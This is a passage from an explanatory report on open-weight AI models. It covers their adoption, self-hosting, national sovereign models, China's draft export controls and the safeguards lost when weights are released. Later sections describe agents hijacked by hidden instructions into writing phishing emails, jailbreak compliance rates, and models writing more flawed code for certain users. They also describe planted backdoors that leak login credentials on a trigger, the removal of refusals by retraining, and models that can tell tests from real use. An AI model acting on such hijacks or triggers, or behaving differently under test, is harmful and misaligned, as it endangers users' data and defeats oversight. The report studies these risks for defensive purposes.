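They suggest that switching costs, brand loyalty or a lack of information kept customers where they were. On OpenRouter, switching takes almost no technical work, so the remaining obstacles are things like testing the new model or persuading a legal department to approve a Chinese supplier. The customers may also have been right to stay. If public benchmarks overstate open models' abilities as much as CAISI's and LessWrong's comparisons suggest, then some of the "better" open models were not better at the customers' work, and the estimated savings are too high.

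Use has since grown quickly. By July 2026, open models accounted for 69.1% of the tokens on OpenRouter that could be assigned to an open or a closed model, according to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* by the investor Tunguz. Companies' use of Chinese models there rose from 4.5% of tokens in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a Swiss report quoted by RedMonk and relayed by @IT. Fireworks, one of the larger hosts, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, which Cloutier and colleagues note is twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

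These numbers overstate how far customers have left the closed companies. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models, while many large businesses buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Open models' share of tokens is also larger than their share of spending, because they cost less. If they still cost 87% less per token, their 69% of tokens would be about 23% of spending on OpenRouter, and the 20% in the earlier study would have been about 3%. Download counts don't measure use well either, because one company may download a model once and serve it to millions, while another's automated tests download it every night.

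OpenRouter and Fireworks also count only rented use, so their figures don't show how many companies run models on their own machines. The rise does show that many developers will leave closed models for an open one when it is good and cheap. That supports the exit thesis when it comes to choosing a supplier, but most of these developers still depend on somebody else's computers.

### What a self-hoster still needs

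Even CAISI rented hardware to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on Nvidia chips in the cloud. It kept control of its data by not using Z.ai's service or third-party hosts, but it still needed a cloud company, a chip maker and a download site.

Chips are the hardest of these to replace. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese entities after learning that data centres elsewhere in Asia had been renting it to them. A government that controls chip exports can therefore decide who may run a large model, even if everyone has the weights. Huawei's chips are an alternative to Nvidia's, and DeepSeek is moving its software to them, but Huawei's upcoming 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin and reads it about a fifth as fast. Holding K3 would take ten 950DTs or five Rubins.

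A server with eight H200s draws around 10 kilowatts at full load, several times what an ordinary household socket can supply. Staff also have to set up the model correctly, which is harder than it sounds. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and it reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check its setup. A small company might never notice that its copy was underperforming.

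Licences can be another obstacle, especially for the largest models, which are already the hardest to run. @IT reports that Alibaba lets anyone use the 27-billion-weight Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source licence but restricts commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-weight version. It also reports that Moonshot set stricter terms for Kimi K3 than for K2.

Most people get the model files from Hugging Face. Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the site for $12.93 billion, as The Next Web reported, and promised to leave it open. If Nvidia keeps the promise, little changes for users. But the leading maker of AI chips would own the main place to find models, and it could favour those that run best on its own hardware. Other sites can offer the same files where the licence allows it, but storing them is expensive. QuantTrio asks for donations because storage on Hugging Face has become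 its main bottleneck. Downloading K3 alone takes about three hours at a gigabit per second, and over a day on a 100-megabit home connection.

### Who has a working exit

Large companies are best able to leave closed providers. They can pay for two servers and the engineers to run them, and they can retrain a smaller model for their own use, as Thomson Reuters did with Qwen. They can't switch for work that needs the newest closed models, and their alternatives are weaker if they refuse to use Chinese models.

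Small companies can switch within days from OpenAI or Anthropic to a company that hosts open models, at a much lower price. They still have to send their data to that host, unless a small model running on a single graphics card of their own is good enough for their confidential work. It may be for a law office that wants to search its own files.

Universities are in between. A department might share one eight-chip server, which is enough to run Ergo at 4 bits or the compressed version of K3. Some safety research, including work by AISI's Model Transparency team, needs direct access to the weights, which closed providers don't usually sell. But retraining a model takes far more memory than running it, so few universities could alter K3 much, and most will work on smaller models.

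Households with a good graphics card can run a private model that nobody can take away, if they accept much weaker performance. Otherwise they can use a strong open model through a host, usually in somebody else's app. Epoch estimates that models that run on consumer cards trail the best by a year or less. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the people who protested against losing it could probably run something as capable at home today, though it would not be the model they wanted.

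## Do open weights make governments independent?

Governments, like businesses, depend on foreign AI companies, but losing access could close courts and tax offices as well as cost money. Many governments now pursue "AI sovereignty", which loosely means control over how people build, use and govern AI within the country. Few people think a country can become fully self-sufficient in AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026), a memo based partly on a workshop in June, suggests "AI agency" as a more practical term, meaning a country's ability to make and carry out choices that serve its interests. By that standard, a government can import most of its AI and still be sovereign, provided no supplier can use those imports to dictate its decisions.

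Most of the demand comes from a fear of depending on the United States and China. Governments also dislike sending local data and money abroad for products that handle local languages badly. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 added to the fear. The US government acted because it thought the model dangerous, but according to Stanford FSI, people abroad worried mainly that the US had a "kill switch" over the model. Large cross-border dangers such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases rarely come up in these debates.

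According to the memo, most countries will probably seek firm guarantees of access to foreign models and chips while also building something of their own in case the guarantees fail. Open weights mainly help with the building, because they let a country start from a strong model that somebody else has paid to train.

### National models on foreign weights

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counted 139 government-backed AI projects outside the US and China as of January 2026, 50 of them language models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of that count, found that 40 of the language-model projects disclosed their method. Of these, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 started from an existing open-weight model, and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used an existing model named a base model 36 times in total, since some used several.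 Meta's Llama appears 14 times, models from the French company Mistral 7 times, Google's Gemma 6 times and Alibaba's Qwen 5 times.

Singapore's SEA-LION is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The government launched the programme behind it in December 2023 with S$70 million, and the developers have since built versions on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Chile's Latam-GPT starts from Llama and aims to handle Latin American language and culture better than imported models do. The United Arab Emirates released K2-Think, a model for reasoning tasks such as mathematics, in September 2025. A state university and the Abu Dhabi company G42 built it on Qwen 2.5, months after the country announced Stargate UAE, a large data centre project with American partners. The UAE therefore relies on both Chinese weights and American chips.

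These countries avoid the cost of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. China Telecom used 8,192 Huawei processors to pretrain a model with 285 billion weights, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). At $3 per chip-hour, the invented price in the self-hosting example, renting that many chips would cost about $590,000 a day. A government that starts from Llama or Qwen pays for further training, local data and staff instead.

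A government that adapts a foreign open-weight model still imports its design, most of its knowledge and any hidden behaviour the developer trained into it. It usually imports the chips too. Local training can make the model much better at Thai or Indonesian without changing any of this. According to Stanford FSI, many national projects also lack clear funding and technical expertise, so an announced model may be far from ready for daily use in a ministry.

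National projects also add to the supply of open-weight models. By Consensus Drift's count, 43 of the 50 language-model projects have published their weights or promised to. Oman's Moein is one of the exceptions, because the government keeps it for internal use.

### How a copy ages

A government can keep any open-weight model it has downloaded, but the developer has no obligation to publish the next one. This is the main limit on what open weights can do for a government.

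A frozen copy of a model falls behind quickly. If it trails the best model by six months on the day of download, it trails by 18 months a year later and by 30 months after two years. A government that switches to a new open model every six months, each one six months behind at release, never trails by more than a year. National models often start out behind. The UAE's K2-Think was built on Qwen 2.5, which Alibaba published in September 2024, a year before K2-Think's release.

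How much this matters depends on the work. A model that translates official letters well in 2026 will translate them just as well in 2030, as long as the hardware lasts and staff give it new laws and vocabulary. But a model that defends a power grid against hackers will become less effective as the attackers' models improve. Kimi K3 got clearly further than GLM-5.2 in AISI's simulated network attack, though both came out in the same summer. A security agency that had settled on GLM-5.2 would soon have faced attackers with a stronger model.

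The earlier bargaining example can show how a government's position changes as its fallback ages. In that example, a customer with a fallback worth 70 got a benefit of 80 from the deal, so it would lose 10 if cut off, while a customer with no fallback would lose 45. Suppose the value of the service then rises from 100 to 140.

| Customer's fallback | Loss from a cut-off when the service is worth 100 | Loss when it is worth 140 |
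|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 65 |
| A copy worth 70, never replaced | 10 | 30 |
| A copy worth 70, later replaced by one worth 110 | 10 | 10 |

The old copy still more than halves the damage from being cut off, so it is worth keeping. But the provider's threat to cut the customer off is three times as strong as before, and only a newer copy weakens it again.

A government also has to repeat its local training for each new base model. It can reuse its language data and tests, which makes them a safer investment than any one model, but it can't reuse the fine-tuned weights, because they only work with the model they came from. If Llama or Qwen releases stop, the government has to find another base model of similar quality or train its own.

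### China's draft export catalogue

China supplies most of the strongest open models, and its government has begun to assert some control over them. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the national catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

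The draft would restrict the core technology of the largest and best models, including their weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, meeting any one of three conditions would be enough:

- developers used at least 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train the model
- the model has at least two trillion weights
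- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities at the time of export

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, worked out which models this would cover. By 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold. The most computation any had used was about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models had crossed the size threshold: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek and Z.ai were at around one trillion weights, and ChinaTalk expects their next models to exceed the size threshold, though developers could choose to stay just below it. The ranking test is the least predictable because the ministries did not name a ranking body and they count measures as different as performance, training efficiency and number of requests. A popular but mediocre model might therefore qualify.

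How a model leaves China also matters. The Commerce Ministry set out its position in a question-and-answer statement, which Phoenix New Media published as 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). For a model above the thresholds, it comes to this:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or online software | No control |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | No control |
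| As weights already public | No control |
| As newly published open weights | Licence, granted automatically on filing |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As a deployment on other infrastructure abroad | Licence |

The ministry would thus leave foreigners free to rent a Chinese model but control the delivery of copies, which is the reverse of what a government seeking independence would want. The exception for open releases softens this a great deal, because a published model stays free of controls. But developers would first have to file for permission to publish.

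Beijing describes the filing as a formality. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, says approval would be immediate and the vast majority of AI technologies would remain free to export. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says nobody yet knows what the fast procedure will mean in practice, and that the paperwork could delay or prevent deals with foreign cloud companies, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. Even if officials approve every filing at first, the procedure would let them start refusing some later.

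The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from criminals and hostile groups, and the draft does include outright bans on AI for generating malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk also sees the draft as a tool of leverage. In recent years the catalogue has mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. There is also a precedent in software from 2020. President Trump, then in his first term, was threatening to ban TikTok if its Chinese owner did not sell the American business, and Beijing responded by putting algorithms in the catalogue (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). The ministry also promises easier exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. Access to the best Chinese weights could then depend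 partly on a country's relations with Beijing.

One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology on the draft list, even if the export was already under way. This covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, transferring control of its Chinese owner to foreigners, and any other case the ministry later names. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that registration is not a licence and that companies should not treat the proposed restrictions or exceptions as already in force. The firm says that licensing a model's weights to foreigners requires registration.

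It is less clear how this applies to weights that anyone can download. The registration form has a field for the recipient, but an open release has no particular recipient. The form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. The newsletter found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing wants the data before deciding what to license.

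The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as a proposal, although the law firm may have written it before the consultation ended. The registration rule stays in place until a final catalogue takes effect.

Chinese companies have kept publishing weights in the meantime. The speech-recognition company iFlytek released a model with 293 billion weights on 22 October, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new AI model* (2026), and China Telecom released one in November. Both are about a seventh of the size that would trigger the controls, so they show little about how Beijing will treat the largest models. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November is better evidence, because it was the strongest open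 model in the world and the ranking test alone would probably have covered it. But ChinaTalk had pointed out that companies have a reason to publish before the final rule arrives, so the number of releases this autumn does not guarantee as many in the spring.

### When developers stop publishing

Companies can stop publishing weights without any order from their government. On 16 November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion weights, but did not publish the weights (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). It had published those of earlier flagship models. Alibaba charges $1.50 per million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, and no other host can undercut that price by serving the same weights.

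The launch came one day after the consultation on the export draft closed. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, connect the launch with a wider turn to caution among Chinese developers after the government's proposal. But Alibaba had other reasons, and revenue may explain the decision as well as regulation does. Consensus Drift noted months before the draft that the company was signalling a more closed approach, and the draft would have let it publish after a filing.

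The models that developers still publish may also be less useful for some government work. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. The companies say they also improved the models' defensive skills. But a government that wants to test its own networks by attacking them may find a newer model worse at this than an older one.

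Meta's change of course affected more national projects than Alibaba's. Meta had published Llama's weights for years, but in April 2026 it kept those of Llama's successor, Muse Spark, private. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological abilities had crossed the company's own "high risk" threshold. In August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times, *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched*, 2026). Meta now decides model by model, so a government that built on Llama cannot tell in advance whether the next model's weights will be published.

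Llama and Qwen account for 19 of the 36 base models that national projects disclosed. Their developers, Meta and Alibaba, have both kept a leading model closed within eight months.

This hurts national projects less than it may seem. Few governments could retrain a model with 2.4 trillion weights, and few would need to do so to answer citizens' questions in Greek. They mostly start from much smaller models, and Alibaba has promised to release smaller versions of Qwen4 soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. The loss is greater for a government that hoped to run a near-frontier model on its own machines, for example for intelligence analysis or cyber defence.

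### One dependency for another?

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that open weights offer Europe less independence than they appear to. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Chinese companies dominate the supply of open models, and Mistral, Europe's leading developer, trails the best American and Chinese systems by 6 to 12 months on standard benchmarks. A downloaded model also comes without the security tools, legal compliance and support that closed providers sell with theirs, and Europe is short of engineers who could build these. A ministry that adopts Qwen without ever acquiring the skills to maintain or replace it will need Alibaba again in two years.

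The two dependencies differ in whether the supplier can cut off a model already in use. After Washington's order on Fable 5, no customer could keep using the model. If Beijing banned all exports of weights, every ministry that already had Qwen on its own servers could keep using it. The government would lose future improvements but would have time to find another base model, perhaps years for routine office work and months for cyber defence, and could negotiate while its services kept running.

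Such a ban would also hurt Beijing. ChinaTalk credits open weights with winning Chinese companies trust and customers around the world. Stanford FSI argues that countries that control scarce goods such as minerals may be able to use that leverage only once, because the other side then looks for new suppliers. This should be even more true of weights, since customers keep the models they already have while they look.

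The reply is right about the strength of the tie, but it depends on there being other suppliers. Amazon's Ergo is an American alternative, though weaker than the best Chinese models. Shivam reports that Nvidia set up a group in March 2026 to develop open frontier models with companies including Mistral and India's Sarvam. Switzerland, Spain and an EU consortium are among those training models from scratch. CFG wants the EU to direct some of its roughly €2 trillion a year in public purchasing towards European open-weight developers, without forcing agencies to use open models where closed ones are much better. Without public buyers, European developers may have little reason to keep publishing their weights.

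Middle powers could also pool their purchasing to support a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, outside the American and Chinese ones. Stanford FSI doubts this will be easy, because each country would rather others paid, and Washington might offer some of them separate deals to break up the group. Guaranteed access to American frontier models is an alternative, mainly for countries with something to trade; the memo's examples are India's data and Brazil's energy. Poorer countries without such assets have the most to gain from free weights but are the least likely to have the chips and engineers to run them.

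Several governments that already have a national model may be constrained more by access to chips than by access to weights. Under a US rule of November 2026, exporters of certain advanced chips need case-by-case approval for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to AnJie Broad's *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026). Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all have government-backed models built on foreign open weights. They can keep their copies whatever the US decides, but they may need its permission to buy faster machines to run them on.

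## Does holding the weights mean controlling the model?

Someone who keeps a model on their own machines controls where it runs. Control may also mean changing how the model behaves and knowing what it will do, but open weights only partly allow the first and do little to help with the second.

Companies that sell open models to cautious customers mostly promise control over where the models run. According to ITPro's *TrendAI targets open weight model gains with Nvidia Nemotron deal*, the security firm TrendAI offers Nvidia's open Nemotron models inside customers' own data centres, where the customers decide which version runs and who can use it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a computer security professor at New York University, compares an open model to a helper that people can take home and use as they like.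 But the new owner still inherits the results of the developer's training.

### What the developer leaves in the weights

After pretraining, a developer trains the model on examples of good and bad answers, from which it learns when to refuse, what tone to take and how to handle disputed subjects. Both stages adjust the same weights, so a download contains the results of both, with no separate list of values or forbidden topics that the owner could edit.

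Chinese developers have to consider the state's wishes at this stage. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes a July 2026 study which found that China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk. Beyond censorship, Lingua Sinica points to the older practice of "public opinion guidance", in which officials shape what people do get to read. A model trained this way may answer a sensitive question at length and still give a one-sided account.

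Western models have leanings too. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama, on foreign-policy questions such as when to escalate a crisis, and found that their preferences differed notably.

### Tests of political slant

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The political part used 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That ratio doesn't show how often DeepSeek's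 models did this, and the rate could still be low.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model, which Moonshot released in November 2025, agreed on average with about 26% of the Party talking points it was asked about in Chinese and 7% in English. The shares were lower still in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek test, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

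CAISI has a stake in the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But researchers elsewhere found slant in the same direction. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some Chinese and some that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official Chinese guidance. They asked each question three times and worked in several languages. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study. The study is qualitative, so it shows what kinds of slant exist but not how common they are.

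A model's answers often depend on the language of the question, but not consistently. In the same study, Alibaba's Qwen3 defended the government's actions in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International when asked in Thai and Hindi. The fact-checking site StopFake reports an audit that put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models. DeepSeek's answers were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts, found nearly the same refusals and official positions in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. It tested the chatbots on the companies' own services, where a filter may apply the same limits in every language.

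Downloading a model removes such a filter but not the effects of training. Colville and colleagues compared Kimi K2 Thinking on Moonshot's website with the plain model on Hugging Face. The website version could search the internet, and it gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions it began to answer, then stopped and showed a refusal. The plain model's answers were never cut off, but they kept much closer to the Chinese government's line. The researchers suspect that web search explains the more balanced answers, though they haven't confirmed it. If they are right, an owner can change a model's answers considerably by choosing what it reads.

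### Does fine-tuning remove it?

Owners can also retrain the model. Several companies in the study did, but the slant remained. Abeja, a Japanese company with government grants, built a model on Qwen 2.5 for factories and offices. When the testers asked it in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations next to Beijing's denials, and one answer stated an inclination to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users that runs on a DeepSeek model, gave a balanced answer in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country". When the testers typed "it's" instead of "its", it answered that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times, so the extra training had apparently suppressed the old answer without removing it.

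One company was mainly training for better Japanese and the other for Islamic guidance, so their results don't show that a determined effort would fail. Some developers did try to uncensor DeepSeek. Their versions stopped refusing, but testers still found guided answers in them. Refusals are easy to spot, but to correct a one-sided answer, a developer has to know which subjects are affected and what a fair answer would include, in every language the product supports. Colville and colleagues think most developers lack the time, money and knowledge of China to do this.

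Training aimed at a known fault seems to work better. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes retraining Nvidia's open models in four areas of risk. The company paired each request the model should decline with a similar one it should fulfil, so that a model couldn't pass the tests by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) reports that the models improved with little computing power and kept their general abilities. Scale sells this service, so its account needs independent confirmation, but owners can plausibly change behaviour they know how to test for.

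However, the person asking the questions usually doesn't hold the weights. Colville and colleagues found that a Qwen-based model from a university in the United Arab Emirates described reports of Emirati abuses in Yemen when answering in English but called them unreliable in Arabic. Indian companies' versions of DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. In these cases, the organizations that adapted the models gained control, and the public got another government's slant. NurAI's users can't inspect or retrain its model because its owner keeps it closed, even though DeepSeek's weights are public.

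### Hijacked agents and faulty code

An owner also loses control if a stranger can redirect the model. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser, are vulnerable because someone can hide instructions in material they read. In CAISI's simulated tests, agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In one set of tests, the newer DeepSeek V3.1 wrote phishing emails in 48% of the hijack attempts, and the leading American model in none. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's refusals. When it was used, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

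These weaknesses come from how a developer trains a model, not from publishing the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. In July 2026, NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* found the model potentially more robust against both kinds of attack than other Chinese open models CAISI had tested.

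Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, cites two studies of AI-written code. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. In June 2026 the American government contractor Booz Allen told four Chinese coding models that the user worked for the US government, and three of them wrote more vulnerable code. The vulnerability score of the worst, Qwen3-Coder, rose 130%.

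Neither study shows that anyone planned this. Training a model to treat some subjects as hostile might make its work worse whenever those subjects come up, but outsiders can't check this because they can't see the training data. An owner who knows about the effect can leave such details out of requests and scan the code for flaws, which is sensible with any model.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone deliberately plants in a model. The model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, then does what that person wanted. In 2026 two groups of researchers showed that outsiders can plant one in an open model, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, altered a small Qwen 2.5 model that users had downloaded more than 9.5 million times in two months of late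 2025. When the altered version ran inside a coding tool and received its trigger, it handed over the project's login credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

Someone can also plant a backdoor in a model before it is published, with or without the developer's knowledge. Research by Anthropic and Britain's AISI, which the Manhattan Institute cites, found that as few as 250 doctored training documents can create one. The institute also says there is no public evidence that a state has put a backdoor in a Chinese model.

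Ordinary testing is bad at finding triggers because it samples requests. If a fault shows up in a share p of requests, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. With 1,000 tests:

| How often the fault appears | Chance that all 1,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 request in 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 request in a million | 99.9% |

Tests of this size will detect a political slant that affects several answers in a hundred. A backdoor's trigger can be rarer than anything in the table, because whoever plants it can choose an input that nobody would type by accident. ProjectDiscovery's researchers say that almost nothing companies run today would detect such a backdoor.

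### The duties that pass to the user

*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced guidance on these problems from Microsoft and Nvidia on 16 October. Both companies had backed the July letter in favour of open weights, which promised customers more control, and their guidance describes the work that comes with that control. A provider of a closed model often supplies guardrails and security monitoring. An open model often comes as a file without them, so its new owner has to add whatever protection the intended use requires. The guidance sorts the risks into five categories (cybersecurity, data protection, content, bias, and how people interact with AI) and 30 narrower types.

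It tells companies to establish where a model came from before they test how it behaves. A cryptographic signature, a code that only the publisher can produce for a given file, lets a company confirm that nobody has altered its copy since publication. Testing can't replace this: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. A signature would reveal an alteration like the ones ProjectDiscovery and Pillar made, but not a trigger already in the model when the developer signed it.

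Companies then have to watch for newly reported vulnerabilities, new ways of misusing the model and changes at the sites that distribute it. They should act quickly, since attackers read the same reports. Retraining may take too long, so the guidance recommends protections outside the model that can be updated quickly, such as filters on requests and answers, access limits and human oversight. These can also limit the damage from a trigger nobody has found, since a model can't leak credentials it has no access to.

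Checking and monitoring an open model costs money, which reduces its value as a fallback, as switching costs do. Shared tools could lower these costs. On 1 December Nvidia launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests that uses the guidance's list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. Scale had to write some tests itself because no public ones covered those risks.

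### What inspection can show

Customers of a closed model can't examine a copy of it, and their test results may stop being valid whenever the provider changes the model. If Anthropic had kept its policy of silently degrading some answers, customers would have had only the answers to judge by. But a closed provider knows what it trained on and can fix a fault for everyone at once. Owners of a downloaded copy have to fix faults themselves, although their test results stay valid as long as the copy and its settings don't change. Even compressing a model to save memory can change its behaviour. Colville and colleagues cite studies in which uncensored versions became censored again after compression.

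The letter that Microsoft organised lists inspection among the things anyone can do with open weights. A programmer can read software line by line, but weights are billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them what a model will say. Inspectors can compare two versions of a model number by number, which shows which numbers changed but not what the changes do. They can also record a model's internal activity as it answers and link some patterns to behaviours such as refusing. People who strip refusals from open models rely on such patterns. But no current method can show that a model has no hidden trigger.

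Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the government could set standards for trustworthy models because backdoors and ideological alignment are both measurable. CAISI's work supports the claim about ideological alignment. A test can confirm a backdoor that somebody already suspects, but a model could pass and still have one that the testers missed.

Open weights let many more people inspect a model. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* credits them with greater transparency and widespread red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Since everyone can download the same file, a fault that one team finds is present in every unaltered copy. Being able to download the weights also let CAISI test DeepSeek's models on its own terms. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, an open-source body, argues in Cybernews' *Open models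 promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that people can fix flaws they can see. But each owner still has to install the fix, and older models with known weaknesses remain popular.

Without the training data, a tester who finds a slant or a trigger usually can't trace where it came from. If developers published the data, inspectors could search it for planted documents, though there might be only 250 among billions.

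## Which safeguards end when weights are released?

Companies that run their own copy of a model take over responsibility for its safeguards, and careful ones add filters and watch for abuse. Someone who wants to use the model for a crime has no reason to do either. The broadest version of the claim that releasing weights ends safeguards would be that it removes every control point at once.

Following a model from the choice of its training data to the day its developer withdraws it shows which safeguards end when its weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) goes through these stages for open models. Concordia AI works on AI safety. Z.AI publishes the weights of its own GLM models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien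 and colleagues, 2026) covers many of the same issues in a list of 16 unsolved problems.

| Control point | Who holds it for a closed model | Who holds it for an open model | What release changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Developer | Developer | Mostly lasts |
| Training | Developer | Developer, then anyone who retrains the model | Others can undo it |
| Tests before release | Developer and outside testers | The same | Remains, but there is only one chance |
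| Publication | Developer, who can reverse it | Developer | Becomes irreversible |
| Hosting | Developer and licensed clouds | Any host or user | Spreads to many parties |
| Account checks | Developer or cloud | Each host | Become optional |
| Filters | Developer | Each host or user | Become optional |
| Monitoring | Developer | Each host, for its own customers | Ends for the developer |
| Updates | Developer, for everyone | Each owner decides | Developer can no longer impose them |
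| Withdrawal | Developer | Sites and hosts can drop the model | Copies remain |

Releasing weights therefore ends only some safeguards. The developer keeps the controls that apply before anyone has used the model but loses those that respond to evidence of harm. This is why Amodei wants that evidence before release.

### Before publication

Developers of both closed and open models choose the training data, train the model and decide which tests it has to pass. But the developer of a closed model can also correct mistakes after release.

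Developers of open-weight and closed models both train them to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can undo these refusals with further training, and companies sometimes weaken them by accident when they adapt a model to harmless work.

Testing a model only in the form its developer publishes therefore underestimates the danger, and testers also need to examine altered versions like those other people could make. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of retrained versions before release. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-equipped team could get it to do, and withholding it at a level of ability that might be acceptable in a closed model. They would suspend the release of any model that crosses a "red line" in areas such as biological weapons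 or hacking, and release borderline models only in stages or to approved users.

Even thorough tests can miss problems, partly because models are getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. A closed developer can partly compensate by monitoring how customers use the model. An open developer can do the same for a while if it delays releasing the weights. Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 only after vetted security partners had examined the model in controlled settings and other customers had used it through the API. It also warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before the release, according to Ding and Anderson.

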